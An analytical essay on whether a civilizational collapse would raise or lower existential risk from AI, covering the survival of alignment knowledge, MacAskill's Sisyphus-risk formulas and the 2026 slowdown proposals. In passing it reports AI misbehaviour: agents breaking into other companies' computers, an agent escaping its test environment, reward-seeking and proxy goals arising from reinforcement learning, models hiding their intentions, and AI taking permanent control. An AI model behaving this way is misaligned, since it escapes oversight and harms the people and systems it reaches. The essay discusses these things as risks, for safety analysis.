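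Putz, another reader, expects a rebuilt society to search very hard for its predecessor's knowledge. He thinks it could plausibly overcome even serious obstacles, such as having to decipher old hard drives, especially once it was close to building advanced AI.

He is probably right about the effort. But people would want the files most when they were close to advanced AI, perhaps a century after the collapse, and by then most of the drives would have failed. Investors would also look first for knowledge they could sell. That would include some alignment methods, because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. There would be less demand for a test of whether a model is hiding its intentions, although it might be far more important.

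However, survivors might not need the old files if they could rediscover the methods. One reader pointed out that the chance of keeping alignment knowledge is separate from the chance of rediscovering it. Many current alignment methods use reinforcement learning, as do the methods that make models more capable, so anyone who had learned to build advanced AI would already have most of the tools for aligning it.

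The weakness of this argument is that the shared tools can also cause the problem. Rebuilders who rediscovered reinforcement learning could use it to correct a model's behavior, but it could also make that behavior go wrong in new ways. Soubki and colleagues warn that it can amplify undesirable traits without developers noticing. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that training on more varied tasks makes a system more likely to seek reward for its own sake. Developers want varied training because it makes a system useful for more things.

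Chen and colleagues also suggest that alignment could lag behind capabilities because it can take longer to test. A developer can often tell quickly whether a model has become better at mathematics or programming, but some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. A rebuilding civilization would therefore probably rediscover alignment methods, but possibly some years after it needed them.

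### Why the balance matters more than the amount

One reader told MacAskill that losing all alignment knowledge would be worse if all the knowledge of how to build highly effective AI survived.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that people with no records would need 30 years after fast chips returned to build advanced AI, and 40 years of research to learn how to align it. Suppose also that good records of either subject would save 20 years of work on it. The third column of the table assumes a steady pace of alignment research. The last column assumes that the pace triples five years before advanced AI arrives, because researchers then have fairly capable models to study.

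| Knowledge that survives | Advanced AI arrives | Alignment ready at a steady pace | Alignment ready with models to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 10 |
| Neither | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 30 |
| Only how to build AI | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 17 |
| Only how to align AI | Year 30 | Year 20 | Year 20 |

If research proceeded at a steady pace, a civilization that kept its knowledge of both AI development and alignment would build advanced AI ten years before it knew how to align it. A civilization that lost both kinds of knowledge would know far less, but its dangerous period would be just as long. That period would last 30 years if people kept only the knowledge of how to build AI. If they kept only alignment knowledge, they would know how to align advanced AI ten years before they could build it.

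The last case could hardly occur in a pure form, because a textbook on alignment has to explain how people train AI systems. In a milder version, survivors could understand the main dangers and remedies but have lost most of the engineering knowledge needed to make large models work.

The reader who raised the issue of balance also wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might help, because it would give alignment researchers better systems to work on. If only this knowledge survives, having models to study shortens the dangerous period in the table from 30 years to about seven. This is a large reduction, but the case remains the worst of the four.

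The argument becomes stronger if, as the reader assumed, slow chips hold back advanced AI. Suppose no one could build advanced AI before year 30, whatever they knew, but the old methods let people make useful small models from year 5. Researchers would then finish the alignment work in about year 17, 13 years before they needed it. Without the old methods, they would have no such models until year 25 and would finish just in time. In this case, keeping the knowledge of how to build AI makes the second attempt safer.

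But better methods also reduce the number of chips that advanced AI requires, and could plausibly bring it back as much as 20 years sooner. Survivors who kept the methods would get small models earlier, and probably dangerous ones too. Small models may also not show the problems that matter most. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them, but could become dangerous in stronger models. On balance, knowing how to build AI but not how to make it safe still looks like the most dangerous case, though perhaps by a smaller margin than it first appears.

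The balance probably depends on how long the setback lasts. After ten years, both kinds of knowledge would survive, and alignment research might even gain ground. For a while, nobody could train the largest models, but the 1,601 methods that the agents tested needed only about 800 hours of training in total, which one GPU could do in about a month. Evaluating the methods and running the agents took additional hardware, so survivors would work more slowly. They could also study the finished models that still ran on salvaged servers, provided other people were willing to feed them while they did this instead of repairing the grid.

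After a century, the balance between safety knowledge and knowledge of how to build AI would probably be worse. Libraries worldwide own printed textbooks on machine learning, while most alignment research has never appeared on paper. The main snapshot in GitHub's Svalbard archive, from February 2020, should contain the standard programs for training neural networks, but it predates nearly all the alignment research described here.

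If industry disappeared for many generations, people might lose both kinds of knowledge. They would then be roughly where researchers were in the twentieth century, which is a bad position but not the worst one.

### What would be worth saving?

One of MacAskill's readers asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them somewhere safe. MacAskill thought this could be very valuable for its low cost. Another reader offered to add such papers to an existing downloadable archive, which hadn't been updated in a couple of years. A third proposed a record of each year's most important papers.

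Such an archive would be for people about to build advanced AI, perhaps a century after the collapse. Until then it would have no practical use, and hungry people might burn it. It would be more likely to survive if it were stored with manuals on medicine and engineering.

The most useful document would probably be a short, plain account of what went wrong with real AI systems, including the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026. The next most useful would be an explanation of why training can produce goals that nobody intended, with experiments that readers could repeat on simple computers. A good example is the experiment in which an agent learned to go to a coin's usual place instead of to the coin. After that, the archive should describe how to design tests and which remedies failed. Exact recipes for the models of 2026 would be the least useful part.

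All this would be cheap. If each of the 1,601 write-ups by the AI agents ran to ten pages, they would fill about 32 thick books, and a careful selection could fit in one. Printing 1,000 copies of that book at $20 each would cost $20,000. If each copy had a 1% chance of reaching the right readers, independently of the others, 100 copies would give a 63% chance that at least one did, and 1,000 would make it nearly certain. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because a war or a long period of neglect could destroy most libraries together, so it would help to send the copies to many countries and kinds of institution.

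Most existing proposals are meant for more distant readers. In *Sending a message to the future*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) considered how to help another intelligent species that might evolve after human extinction. He estimated that spending about $10 million on a message could reduce the badness of extinction events not caused by AI by about 1/300.

His follow-up post, *Could we send a message to the distant future?*, set the goal of storing 100 megabytes for 500 million years, with at least a 25% chance that a civilization as advanced as humanity in 1900 would find it. He thought preserving the data would be fairly cheap, and the hard part would be getting anyone to find it after the continents had moved. His tentative plan was to bury about 100 full messages and 10,000 or more small maps showing where the messages were.

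Human survivors would be much easier to reach. They would need the message within centuries, they would know where the old cities were, and some could probably still read a language used in 2026. At 1,500 bytes a page, Christiano's 100 megabytes would fill about 67,000 pages, or roughly 130 thick books, far more than an alignment archive would need.

A few projects already store general knowledge for the very long term. Memory of Mankind keeps printed ceramic plates in an Austrian salt mine and gives out ceramic tokens with a map to the site. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* mentions a disk of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that the Arch Mission launched toward Mars in 2018. The paper also proposes storing data on the Moon, ideally including an explanation of how humanity was destroyed. Centauri Dreams' *The Apkallu Initiative* (2018) describes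 a proposed artifact for survivors who have lost every library and become hunter-gatherers again. These projects could carry a warning about AI, but a society about to build AI needs far more detail than one relearning how to farm.

In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano also discussed what a message should contain. He suggested starting with what people today would want to tell their ancestors in the year 1700. The message might include lessons from history and research on how to keep the peace, but leave out engineering hints that would speed up dangerous weapons. He especially wanted to warn readers about alignment, a problem they probably weren't thinking about yet. He believed the warning would put those who worked on it in a qualitatively different position.

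Yet the same interview shows how quickly such advice can go out of date. Christiano said his picture of alignment had changed enormously in six years because he had earlier reasoned incorrectly about many things. He had believed that an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought an AI might only need to respect people's short-term wishes well enough that they could still correct its course later. An archive of his views from 2013 would have preserved a conclusion he soon gave up. An archive made in 2026 should therefore include the evidence and reasons for each piece of advice, and state how uncertain its writers were.

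An alignment archive would also be more useful to some rebuilders than to others. If they worked from old machine learning textbooks, they would probably build neural networks much like those of 2026, and many of the old tests and remedies would apply. If they had to invent AI from scratch, they might build something quite different, and the old methods could mislead them. The explanation of how reward amplifies unintended traits would still hold for any system they trained with reward. The archive would therefore apply best if the knowledge of how to build AI had survived, which is also when people would need it most. For this reason, it would be sensible for libraries to keep a book on alignment with their books on machine learning.

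Christiano's advice to leave out dangerous engineering is hard to follow here, since nobody can explain how training goes wrong without explaining training. Including that explanation would do little harm after a century, when other books would describe the same methods. It could matter more after many generations, because the archive might be the only evidence that such machines had existed. For those readers, it would be safer to describe what the machines did and how they failed, but not how to build them, although even that would tell an ambitious ruler that such machines were possible.

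## Does a collapse raise or lower the total risk, and does its timing matter?

A collapse before the AI transition would lower the total risk of existential catastrophe only if the attempt after recovery were safer than the one the collapse interrupted, and by enough to make up for the chance that industry never returned. A collapse after a successful transition would almost always raise the total risk, because people would have to go through the transition again after already surviving it once. By late 2026, advanced AI looked close enough that a collapse, if one ever happens, is more likely to come after the transition than before it.

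### A collapse before the transition

Whether an early collapse raises or lowers the total risk depends on three probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if there is no collapse, r the chance that civilization recovers from a collapse, and p₂ the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe on the second attempt to develop it. Ignoring other dangers, humanity avoids an existential catastrophe with probability 1 − p₁ if there is no collapse, and with probability r × (1 − p₂) if there is a collapse, because civilization then has to recover and survive the second attempt.

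A collapse therefore lowers the total risk if r × (1 − p₂) is greater than 1 − p₁. Solving for p₂ gives the break-even point:

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁) / r

A collapse lowers the total risk if the second attempt is less risky than this break-even value, and raises it if the second attempt is riskier. This is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate, and the results are only as reliable as the guesses used as inputs. The table gives the break-even p₂ for several values of p₁ and r. "None" means that a collapse would not lower the total risk even if the second attempt were perfectly safe.

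| AI risk without a collapse (p₁) | r = 99% | r = 95% | r = 80% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | None | None |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 38% | None |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 80% |

MacAskill puts r at well over 95%, so the 95% column is slightly more pessimistic than he is. In that column, if AI has a 4% chance of causing ruin, a collapse raises the total risk however safe the second attempt is, because the 5% chance of never recovering already exceeds the risk from AI. If the chance of ruin is 10%, a collapse lowers the total risk only if the second attempt is about half as dangerous as the first. At 50%, the second attempt's risk would have to be below about 47%, and at 90%, below about 89%.

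If people are pessimistic about AI, a small improvement in safety on the second attempt is enough for them to conclude that a collapse lowers the total risk, because they think there is little left to lose. A permanent loss of industry only matters in cases where the future would otherwise have gone well. If p₁ is 90%, those cases make up 10% of the total, so a 5% chance of never recovering adds half a percentage point to the total risk, which a very slightly safer second attempt would offset. If p₁ is 10%, the same 5% chance adds 4.5 percentage points.

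Even if p₁ is high, whether a collapse would lower the total risk depends on why someone is pessimistic. Someone who puts p₁ at 90% because companies are racing might expect a slower, more frightened civilization to do far better, but someone who chose that number because alignment is extremely hard should expect the rebuilders to face the same problem. If worse cooperation then raised p₂ to 95%, a collapse would increase the total risk from 90% to about 95%.

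Serious estimates of p₁ span much of the table's range. Ord's is 10%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. p₁ could be lower than these figures, because most such catastrophes would leave survivors who could recover, or higher, because an AI could take permanent control without killing many people.

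Fairly small disagreements can produce very different values of p₁. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model by Cappelen and colleagues with four layers of protection. Extremely powerful AI might be technically out of reach, or humanity might ban the research. If people built it, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with dangerous goals. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the others have failed, p₁ is about 6%. It rises to 41% if each has a 20% chance, and to 90% if each has a 2.5% chance.

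The break-even formula also leaves out the other dangers of regaining today's technology. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, points out that every rebuilding civilization would have to get through its own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis and other nuclear near misses, which present society has already survived. If repeating that period carried a 3% chance of permanent ruin and r were 95%, the break-even p₂ would drop from about 5% to about 2% with p₁ at 10%, but would hardly change with p₁ at 90%.

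### A collapse after a successful transition

Timing matters because a successful AI transition removes most of the risk that a collapse could avert. The next table shows the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, again with r at 95%. For simplicity, it uses an assumed chance of 100% for a civilization with safely aligned AI and no collapse.

| AI risk at each attempt | Before the transition, no collapse | After the transition, no collapse | Collapse at either time |
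|---|---|---|---|
| First 10%, second 10% | 90% | 100% | 85.5% |
| First 50%, second 50% | 50% | 100% | 47.5% |
| First 90%, second 50% | 10% | 100% | 47.5% |

In the last row, a collapse before the transition improves the odds by 37.5 percentage points, while the same collapse afterwards worsens them by 52.5 points. Even someone very pessimistic about AI should therefore want to prevent a collapse once the transition has gone well. These figures exclude deaths from the collapse itself.

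MacAskill's Sisyphus risk measures part of this loss. In his model, p is the existential risk at the first attempt. If humanity gets through, there is a chance q that a later catastrophe sets technology back by at least a century. Civilization then recovers and makes a second attempt with risk p₂. For the second attempt to end in ruin, people must succeed the first time, suffer the setback, and then fail, so the total risk is

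p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

When both attempts have the same small risk, the total risk is roughly p × (1 + q). A 10% chance of a setback therefore increases the total risk by about a tenth. Here are three of MacAskill's examples.

| Example | p | q | p₂ | Sisyphus risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, equal risk each time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| All of Ord's existential risks this century | 17% | 10% | 17% | 1.4% | 18.4% |
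| AI, with a riskier second attempt | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

In the third example the Sisyphus risk is nearly 40% as large as the original risk from AI.

The effect is proportionally much larger for nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%, since it probably wouldn't kill everyone. MacAskill supposes there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war after the transition that causes a severe setback, and a 10% existential risk at the second attempt. That adds 0.5 percentage points (10% of 5%) and raises the total from nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times the direct figure. If the 5% applies only to worlds that survive the first attempt, and Ord's 17% is right, the addition is closer to 0.4 percentage points. For engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at about 3.3%, a 10% chance of a setback and a 10% risk afterwards would add about one percentage point.

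MacAskill's formula assumes that civilization always recovers. Including the chance that it doesn't gives a total risk of

p + (1 − p) × q × [1 − r × (1 − p₂)]

With p, q and p₂ all at 10% and r at 95%, the loss from a later setback is 1.3%, compared with 0.9% in MacAskill's version. So if r is as low as 95%, nearly a third of the loss from a late collapse comes from the chance of never recovering rather than from repeating the AI transition.

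A civilization could also collapse more than once. To allow for this, MacAskill supposes that every attempt has the same p and q, and calls the eventual risk of ruin E. A civilization that suffers a setback is back where it started and faces E again, so E = p + (1 − p) × q × E. Rearranging gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p) × q)

The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − (1 − p) × q). If p is 10%, a q of 10% gives an eventual risk of 11% and an average of 1.1 attempts. Raising q to 50% gives 18% and 1.8 attempts, and raising it to 90% gives 53% and 5.3 attempts. Repeated collapses therefore matter little unless setbacks are quite likely.

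Under the same formula, when p and q are both 10%, cutting p by one percentage point reduces the eventual risk about ten times as much as cutting q by one point. When p is 50% and q is 10%, cutting p reduces the risk only 3.6 times as much as cutting q. Cutting p helps more because p applies at every attempt, while q matters only by creating extra attempts. But the formula assumes that whatever lowers p today also lowers it after a collapse. That is doubtful for alignment research, much of which might not survive a long dark age.

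### Is alignment a matter of luck or a fixed difficulty?

All these formulas treat each attempt as independent of the others. One of MacAskill's readers objected that the difficulty of alignment may be a fixed fact that people don't know yet. Someone who tosses a coin with either two heads or two tails, without knowing which, should give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, but if it lands heads, they can be sure the second toss will too. If alignment works like that coin, a civilization that has solved it once will solve it again.

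The truth could also be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk of ruin at each attempt, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 91% risk at each attempt. The risk at the first attempt is 10% (90% of 1%, plus 10% of 91%). If alignment is hard, the first attempt will probably fail, so a success would be strong evidence that alignment is easy. It would reduce the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 1%, and the risk at the second attempt would be 1.9%.

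With a 10% chance of a setback, the Sisyphus risk in this example is about 0.17%. If every attempt carried an independent 10% risk, the Sisyphus risk would be 0.9%, about five times as much. For this reason, MacAskill accepted that the risk from alignment should be lower at a second attempt than at the first.

He added that the risk of engineered pandemics seems to depend more on chance than on a fixed but unknown fact, so surviving one period in which many people could make a dangerous virus is weaker evidence of surviving the next. In the example that uses all of Ord's risks, if the AI risk falls from 10% to 1.9% after one success and the others stay the same, the total risk at the second attempt is a little over 9%. The Sisyphus risk is then about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. More than half of it remains after accounting for the objection, but most of that remainder comes from risks unrelated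 to alignment.

How much one civilization's success with AI tells us about the next also depends on why the first succeeded. In the model by Cappelen and colleagues, a technical limit on AI would be the same for every civilization, but a ban would depend on the politics of the time. Alignment and oversight would depend on both the nature of the problem and the people working on it. If the first civilization succeeded because its researchers happened to build an unusually manageable kind of AI, or because one careful company was far ahead of its rivals, the second might not be so lucky. The first success would show that alignment was possible for people with those tools and institutions, but it would be weaker evidence about people who had lost them.

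A collapse before the transition is different because nobody would have succeeded yet, so there would be no success to learn from. If alignment had a fixed difficulty that mattered much more than the care people took, the second attempt would be about as risky as the first, and the collapse would only add the chance of never recovering. A fixed difficulty would therefore weaken the case that an early collapse could help, and would also make a late collapse less harmful than MacAskill's formula suggests.

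### Would aligned AI prevent the repeat?

If people had already built aligned superintelligence, it might stop pandemics and wars before they caused a collapse, or keep running through a collapse. Either would bring q close to zero. One reader thought MacAskill's 10% was too high for this reason.

MacAskill thinks this view is too optimistic about how quickly such protection would arrive. Several rival governments or companies might control superintelligent AI, and they might not trust one another's AI to police the world. AI could improve detection of new diseases while also making biological weapons cheaper and wars faster. He thinks very large mistakes could happen in the first few decades.

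Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful transition. MacAskill first defined success as reaching lasting security, for example with stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. A reader pointed out that a civilization this secure would hardly be in danger of collapse. MacAskill agreed that the relevant moment is when people solve alignment, even for superintelligence, which he expects to happen before good governance. Another reader was unsure which would come first. If governance came first, the dangerous period after the transition could be short, and q would be small.

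Settlements in space could eventually remove the danger, because a disaster on Earth wouldn't reach an independent settlement on another planet or around another star. But one commenter expects a robust civilization on several planets to take quite a long time, even with advanced AI. Another agreed, and estimated that civilization could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to expand beyond the solar system. That would take 40 years if each doubling took a year, or 400 years if each took a decade.

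The transition to advanced AI could itself cause a collapse. One reader warned that if one country seemed about to build AI that would give it control of the future, nuclear-armed rivals might attack first, even if they expected that AI to be fairly benevolent. Some leaders would rather keep their own power than accept even a kind foreign ruler. The annual risk of collapse might therefore be highest in the years just before and after the transition.

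A short setback could also force people to repeat the transition. MacAskill's definition requires a setback of at least 100 years, but a reader argued that ten years could be enough and that setbacks of this size are more likely. Another commenter agreed that 100 years was not quite the right test. If people solve alignment in 2030 and a collapse in 2035 undoes ten years of progress, they return to 2025 technology and may have to try again. The same collapse in 2060 would return them only to 2050 technology, which would already include aligned AI.

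On this view, the danger is greatest soon after the transition. Suppose that setbacks of at least ten years have a 1% chance each year, and that a tenth of them last a century. Any of these setbacks would force a repeat of the transition if it came in the first ten years afterward, but only the century-long ones would in the next 90 years. The chance of a repeat is then about 17% over the century, and more than half of that comes from the first decade.

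This example probably overstates the danger from short setbacks. After ten years, most alignment researchers would still be alive, and copies of the aligned systems would probably still exist somewhere. People would face the same risk again only if they lost every working copy of their aligned AI, or if rivals used the disruption to build one with less care. A century-long setback is much less likely but would leave people far less to start from.

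### What if collapses kept happening?

Each civilization would use up some of the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, but MacAskill's repeated model assumes that the tenth attempt would be no harder than the first. Arepo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, built a set of models that can account for this depletion.

The simplest model divides the future into seven states. Civilization can be preindustrial, industrial, in the current "time of perils" (which began with nuclear weapons in 1945), in a later time of perils after a collapse, settled on several planets, spread across several star systems, or extinct. The user estimates the chance of moving from each state to each of the others, and the model calculates the chance of eventually spreading to other star systems, which Arepo treats as lasting safety. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each next step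 depends only on the present state and not on how civilization got there.

Arepo separates the current time of perils from later ones because all later ones would have little or no fossil fuel, but people living through them could learn from at least one catastrophe and one earlier civilization's technology. The more complex versions also count the collapses, so the chance of success can fall with each one.

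People who use these models reach different answers. In a rough early estimate, Arepo gave humanity a 52% chance of eventually reaching other stars from its present state and a 23% chance from a preindustrial one, which would make losing industry about 56% as bad as extinction. Using a more detailed version of the model, Denkenberger estimated 62% and 45%, which would make the same loss about 27% as bad. Both think a collapse would do lasting damage, but the numbers are personal guesses, and Arepo warns against taking any single result too seriously.

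Shrinking resources matter most if collapses are common. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of ruin from AI, and that half of the attempts that avoid ruin end in a collapse while the rest reach safety. If the chance of recovering from a collapse is always 95%, humanity has about a 79% chance of eventually reaching safety. If shrinking resources reduce the chance of recovery to 80% after the second collapse, 50% after the third and zero after the fourth, the chance of reaching safety falls only to about 73%, because most civilizations would have reached safety or failed before the later collapses could matter.

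Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. In their model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources while its technology grows steadily. The civilization collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It loses part of its technology, stays inactive for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

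Wild West, one of the ten futures, is a fragmented, competitive world. It begins with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so without a random disaster it lasts about 467 years. After a collapse, recovery takes 70 years and the world restarts with only 70 units, which last about 47 years. Later civilizations would have much less time to develop AI, learn to align it and secure their future.

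Across the ten futures, civilization was active between about 38% and 100% of the time. How fast it used resources and what share of them it regained after a collapse consistently had the largest effects. But Blanco and colleagues chose most of their inputs to fit the story of each future rather than taking them from measurements. The model can therefore show how resource limits could turn one collapse into a series, but not how likely that is.

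Neither approach handles AI well. Blanco and colleagues include AI misalignment only as part of a fixed annual chance of disaster. Arepo admits that his models represent AI crudely. Nuclear weapons pose a danger for as long as they exist, whereas he thinks advanced AI would probably lead quickly to extinction, lasting safety, or a world that carries on with a powerful new tool. He would like to split every state into versions before and after advanced AI, but left this out of the first release of his calculator. MacAskill's simpler formula is therefore more useful for the question of whether a collapse comes before or after the AI transition.

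### Which is likely to come first?

The best available starting point is Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of the annual probability of a global loss of industry, which averaged 0.3% in the version that used the conference poll and 0.09% in the version that used Sandberg's inputs. If the annual probability is constant, the probability of at least one collapse in n years is 1 − (1 − annual probability)ⁿ.

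| Annual chance | Basis | Within 5 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Low end, poll version | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.09% | Average, Sandberg | 0.45% | 4.4% |
| 0.3% | Average, poll version | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1% | High end, poll version | 4.9% | 39% |

The two averages give a chance of about 0.45% to 1.5% that a collapse would come first if the transition is five years away, and 4.4% to 14% if it is 50 years away.

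The annual figures are very uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimates for a worldwide cyberattack, a pandemic that halts industry, or a series of electromagnetic pulses. The estimates they found for solar storms disagree widely. One study's estimate was about 0.033% a year for a storm like the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859, while another's was 0.1% a year for a flare 20 times as powerful.

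The Forecasting Research Institute's survey offers a rough check on Sandberg's figure. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance that some catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe does. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it leaves 5% for catastrophes unrelated to AI, or about 0.07% a year, which is close to Sandberg's. However, a disaster could kill that many people without ending industry.

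Forecasts for advanced AI also vary widely. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Artificial general intelligence here means a system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times their cost. The median forecast for its arrival, if it arrives at all, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

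Much shorter forecasts appeared later in the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR, which evaluates AI models, guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

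The recent record favors the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies.

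In the expert survey, for example, the median expert in the spring of 2026 expected the best AI by the end of the year to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed. Five years now seems a better single guess than 50 for when AI will match people at everything. This result doesn't prove that it will happen soon, because software tasks are easier to test than most other work.

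The longer timeline matters even if it is less likely, because it leaves much more time for a collapse. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that the transition is five years away and a 30% chance that it is 50 years away. If the risk of collapse is 0.3% a year, the chance that a collapse comes before the transition is about 5%, and four fifths of that comes from the 50-year case.

The same annual figures give an estimate of q. If civilization remained vulnerable for 50 years after the transition, the chance of a collapse in that time would be between 4.4% and 14%. MacAskill's 10% is consistent with these older estimates, although not every such collapse would cause a setback of a century, and AI could make collapses more or less likely.

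This can change the overall effect of collapse risk, even for someone who thinks an early collapse would help. Suppose that p₁ is 50%, p₂ is 30% and r is 95%, which gives humanity a 66.5% chance of avoiding ruin after a collapse. An early collapse then raises the chance by 16.5 percentage points, from 50%. A collapse after a successful transition lowers it by 33.5 points, from 100%.

Suppose also that the annual chance of collapse is 0.3%, and that civilization remains vulnerable for 50 years after the transition. If the transition is five years away, the possibility of an early collapse raises humanity's overall chances by only about 0.25 percentage points, while the possibility of a late one lowers them by about 2.3. If the transition is 50 years away, the increase is about 2.3 points and the decrease about 2.0, so they nearly cancel. Sandberg's lower annual figure shrinks all these effects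 by roughly two thirds but hardly changes their relative sizes.

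## How does a collapse differ from a deliberate slowdown of AI?

A collapse and a deliberate slowdown would both delay advanced AI, but only a slowdown would spare the people, models and institutions needed to make good use of the delay. The one real advantage of a collapse is that nobody could evade it. Several writers have considered whether a catastrophe might help by delaying AI, and most doubt it.

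### Could a catastrophe buy time?

The idea goes back at least to a 2011 online exchange about whether charities should work on preventing nuclear war. One participant suggested that people might have more time to think about existential risks while they rebuilt society. Another, who was researching charities in this area, doubted that the time would be worth much. They argued, much as Beckstead would in 2015, that people can't usefully plan for an advanced technology until there is a credible research program. A war would also probably harm clear thinking more than the extra time would help it.

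The skeptic guessed that preventing nuclear war would improve humanity's long-term chances by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, and humanity would otherwise have a 1 in 4 chance of handling superintelligent AI well. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20, so the guess implies that a war would have a 2% to 20% chance of preventing an otherwise good outcome. The other participant found at least the lower end plausible, but thought there was a substantial chance that a war would reduce existential risk overall. The skeptic replied that prevention would still have value. If a war is twice as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, preventing it still has a third of its original value (two thirds minus one third).

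Extra years would be more useful now that alignment researchers have real models to test, but a collapse would disable most of the computers that run those models.

In a later discussion, a commenter rejected nuclear war as a way to gain time because it would only delay the problem and would probably leave civilization less able to solve alignment. The commenter preferred to slow AI down and use the time for alignment research, human enhancement and better government. The forum post *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* leaves open whether a collapse would do more than delay the problem. It takes the collapse as given and does not suggest that anyone should want one.

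Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, called for a shutdown of large AI training runs in a March 2023 TIME essay, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk of such runs. He accepted that stopping dangerous AI might mean risking nuclear war, but he did not propose a war to gain time. He argued that humanity would have to get superintelligent AI right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

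Whether his trade is reasonable depends mostly on how likely that failure is. Suppose enforcing a ban adds a 2% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people, and such a war has a 10% chance of permanently ruining humanity. Enforcement then causes 100 million expected deaths and adds 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. Someone who thinks the ban would cut the risk from AI by 30 percentage points will probably accept that, but someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 0.1 points should consider it reckless.

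Researchers have also discussed shutting down electricity to stop a runaway AI, but as a last resort against a system already out of control.

### The proposals of late 2026

By the fall of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were calling for some kind of slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

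On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education technology writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

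OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. A developer can evidently resume after a deliberate pause with its staff and models intact, but a collapse would rule that out.

A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting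 that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

Four days after the OpenAI essay, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But he thought limiting perplexity had serious drawbacks. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

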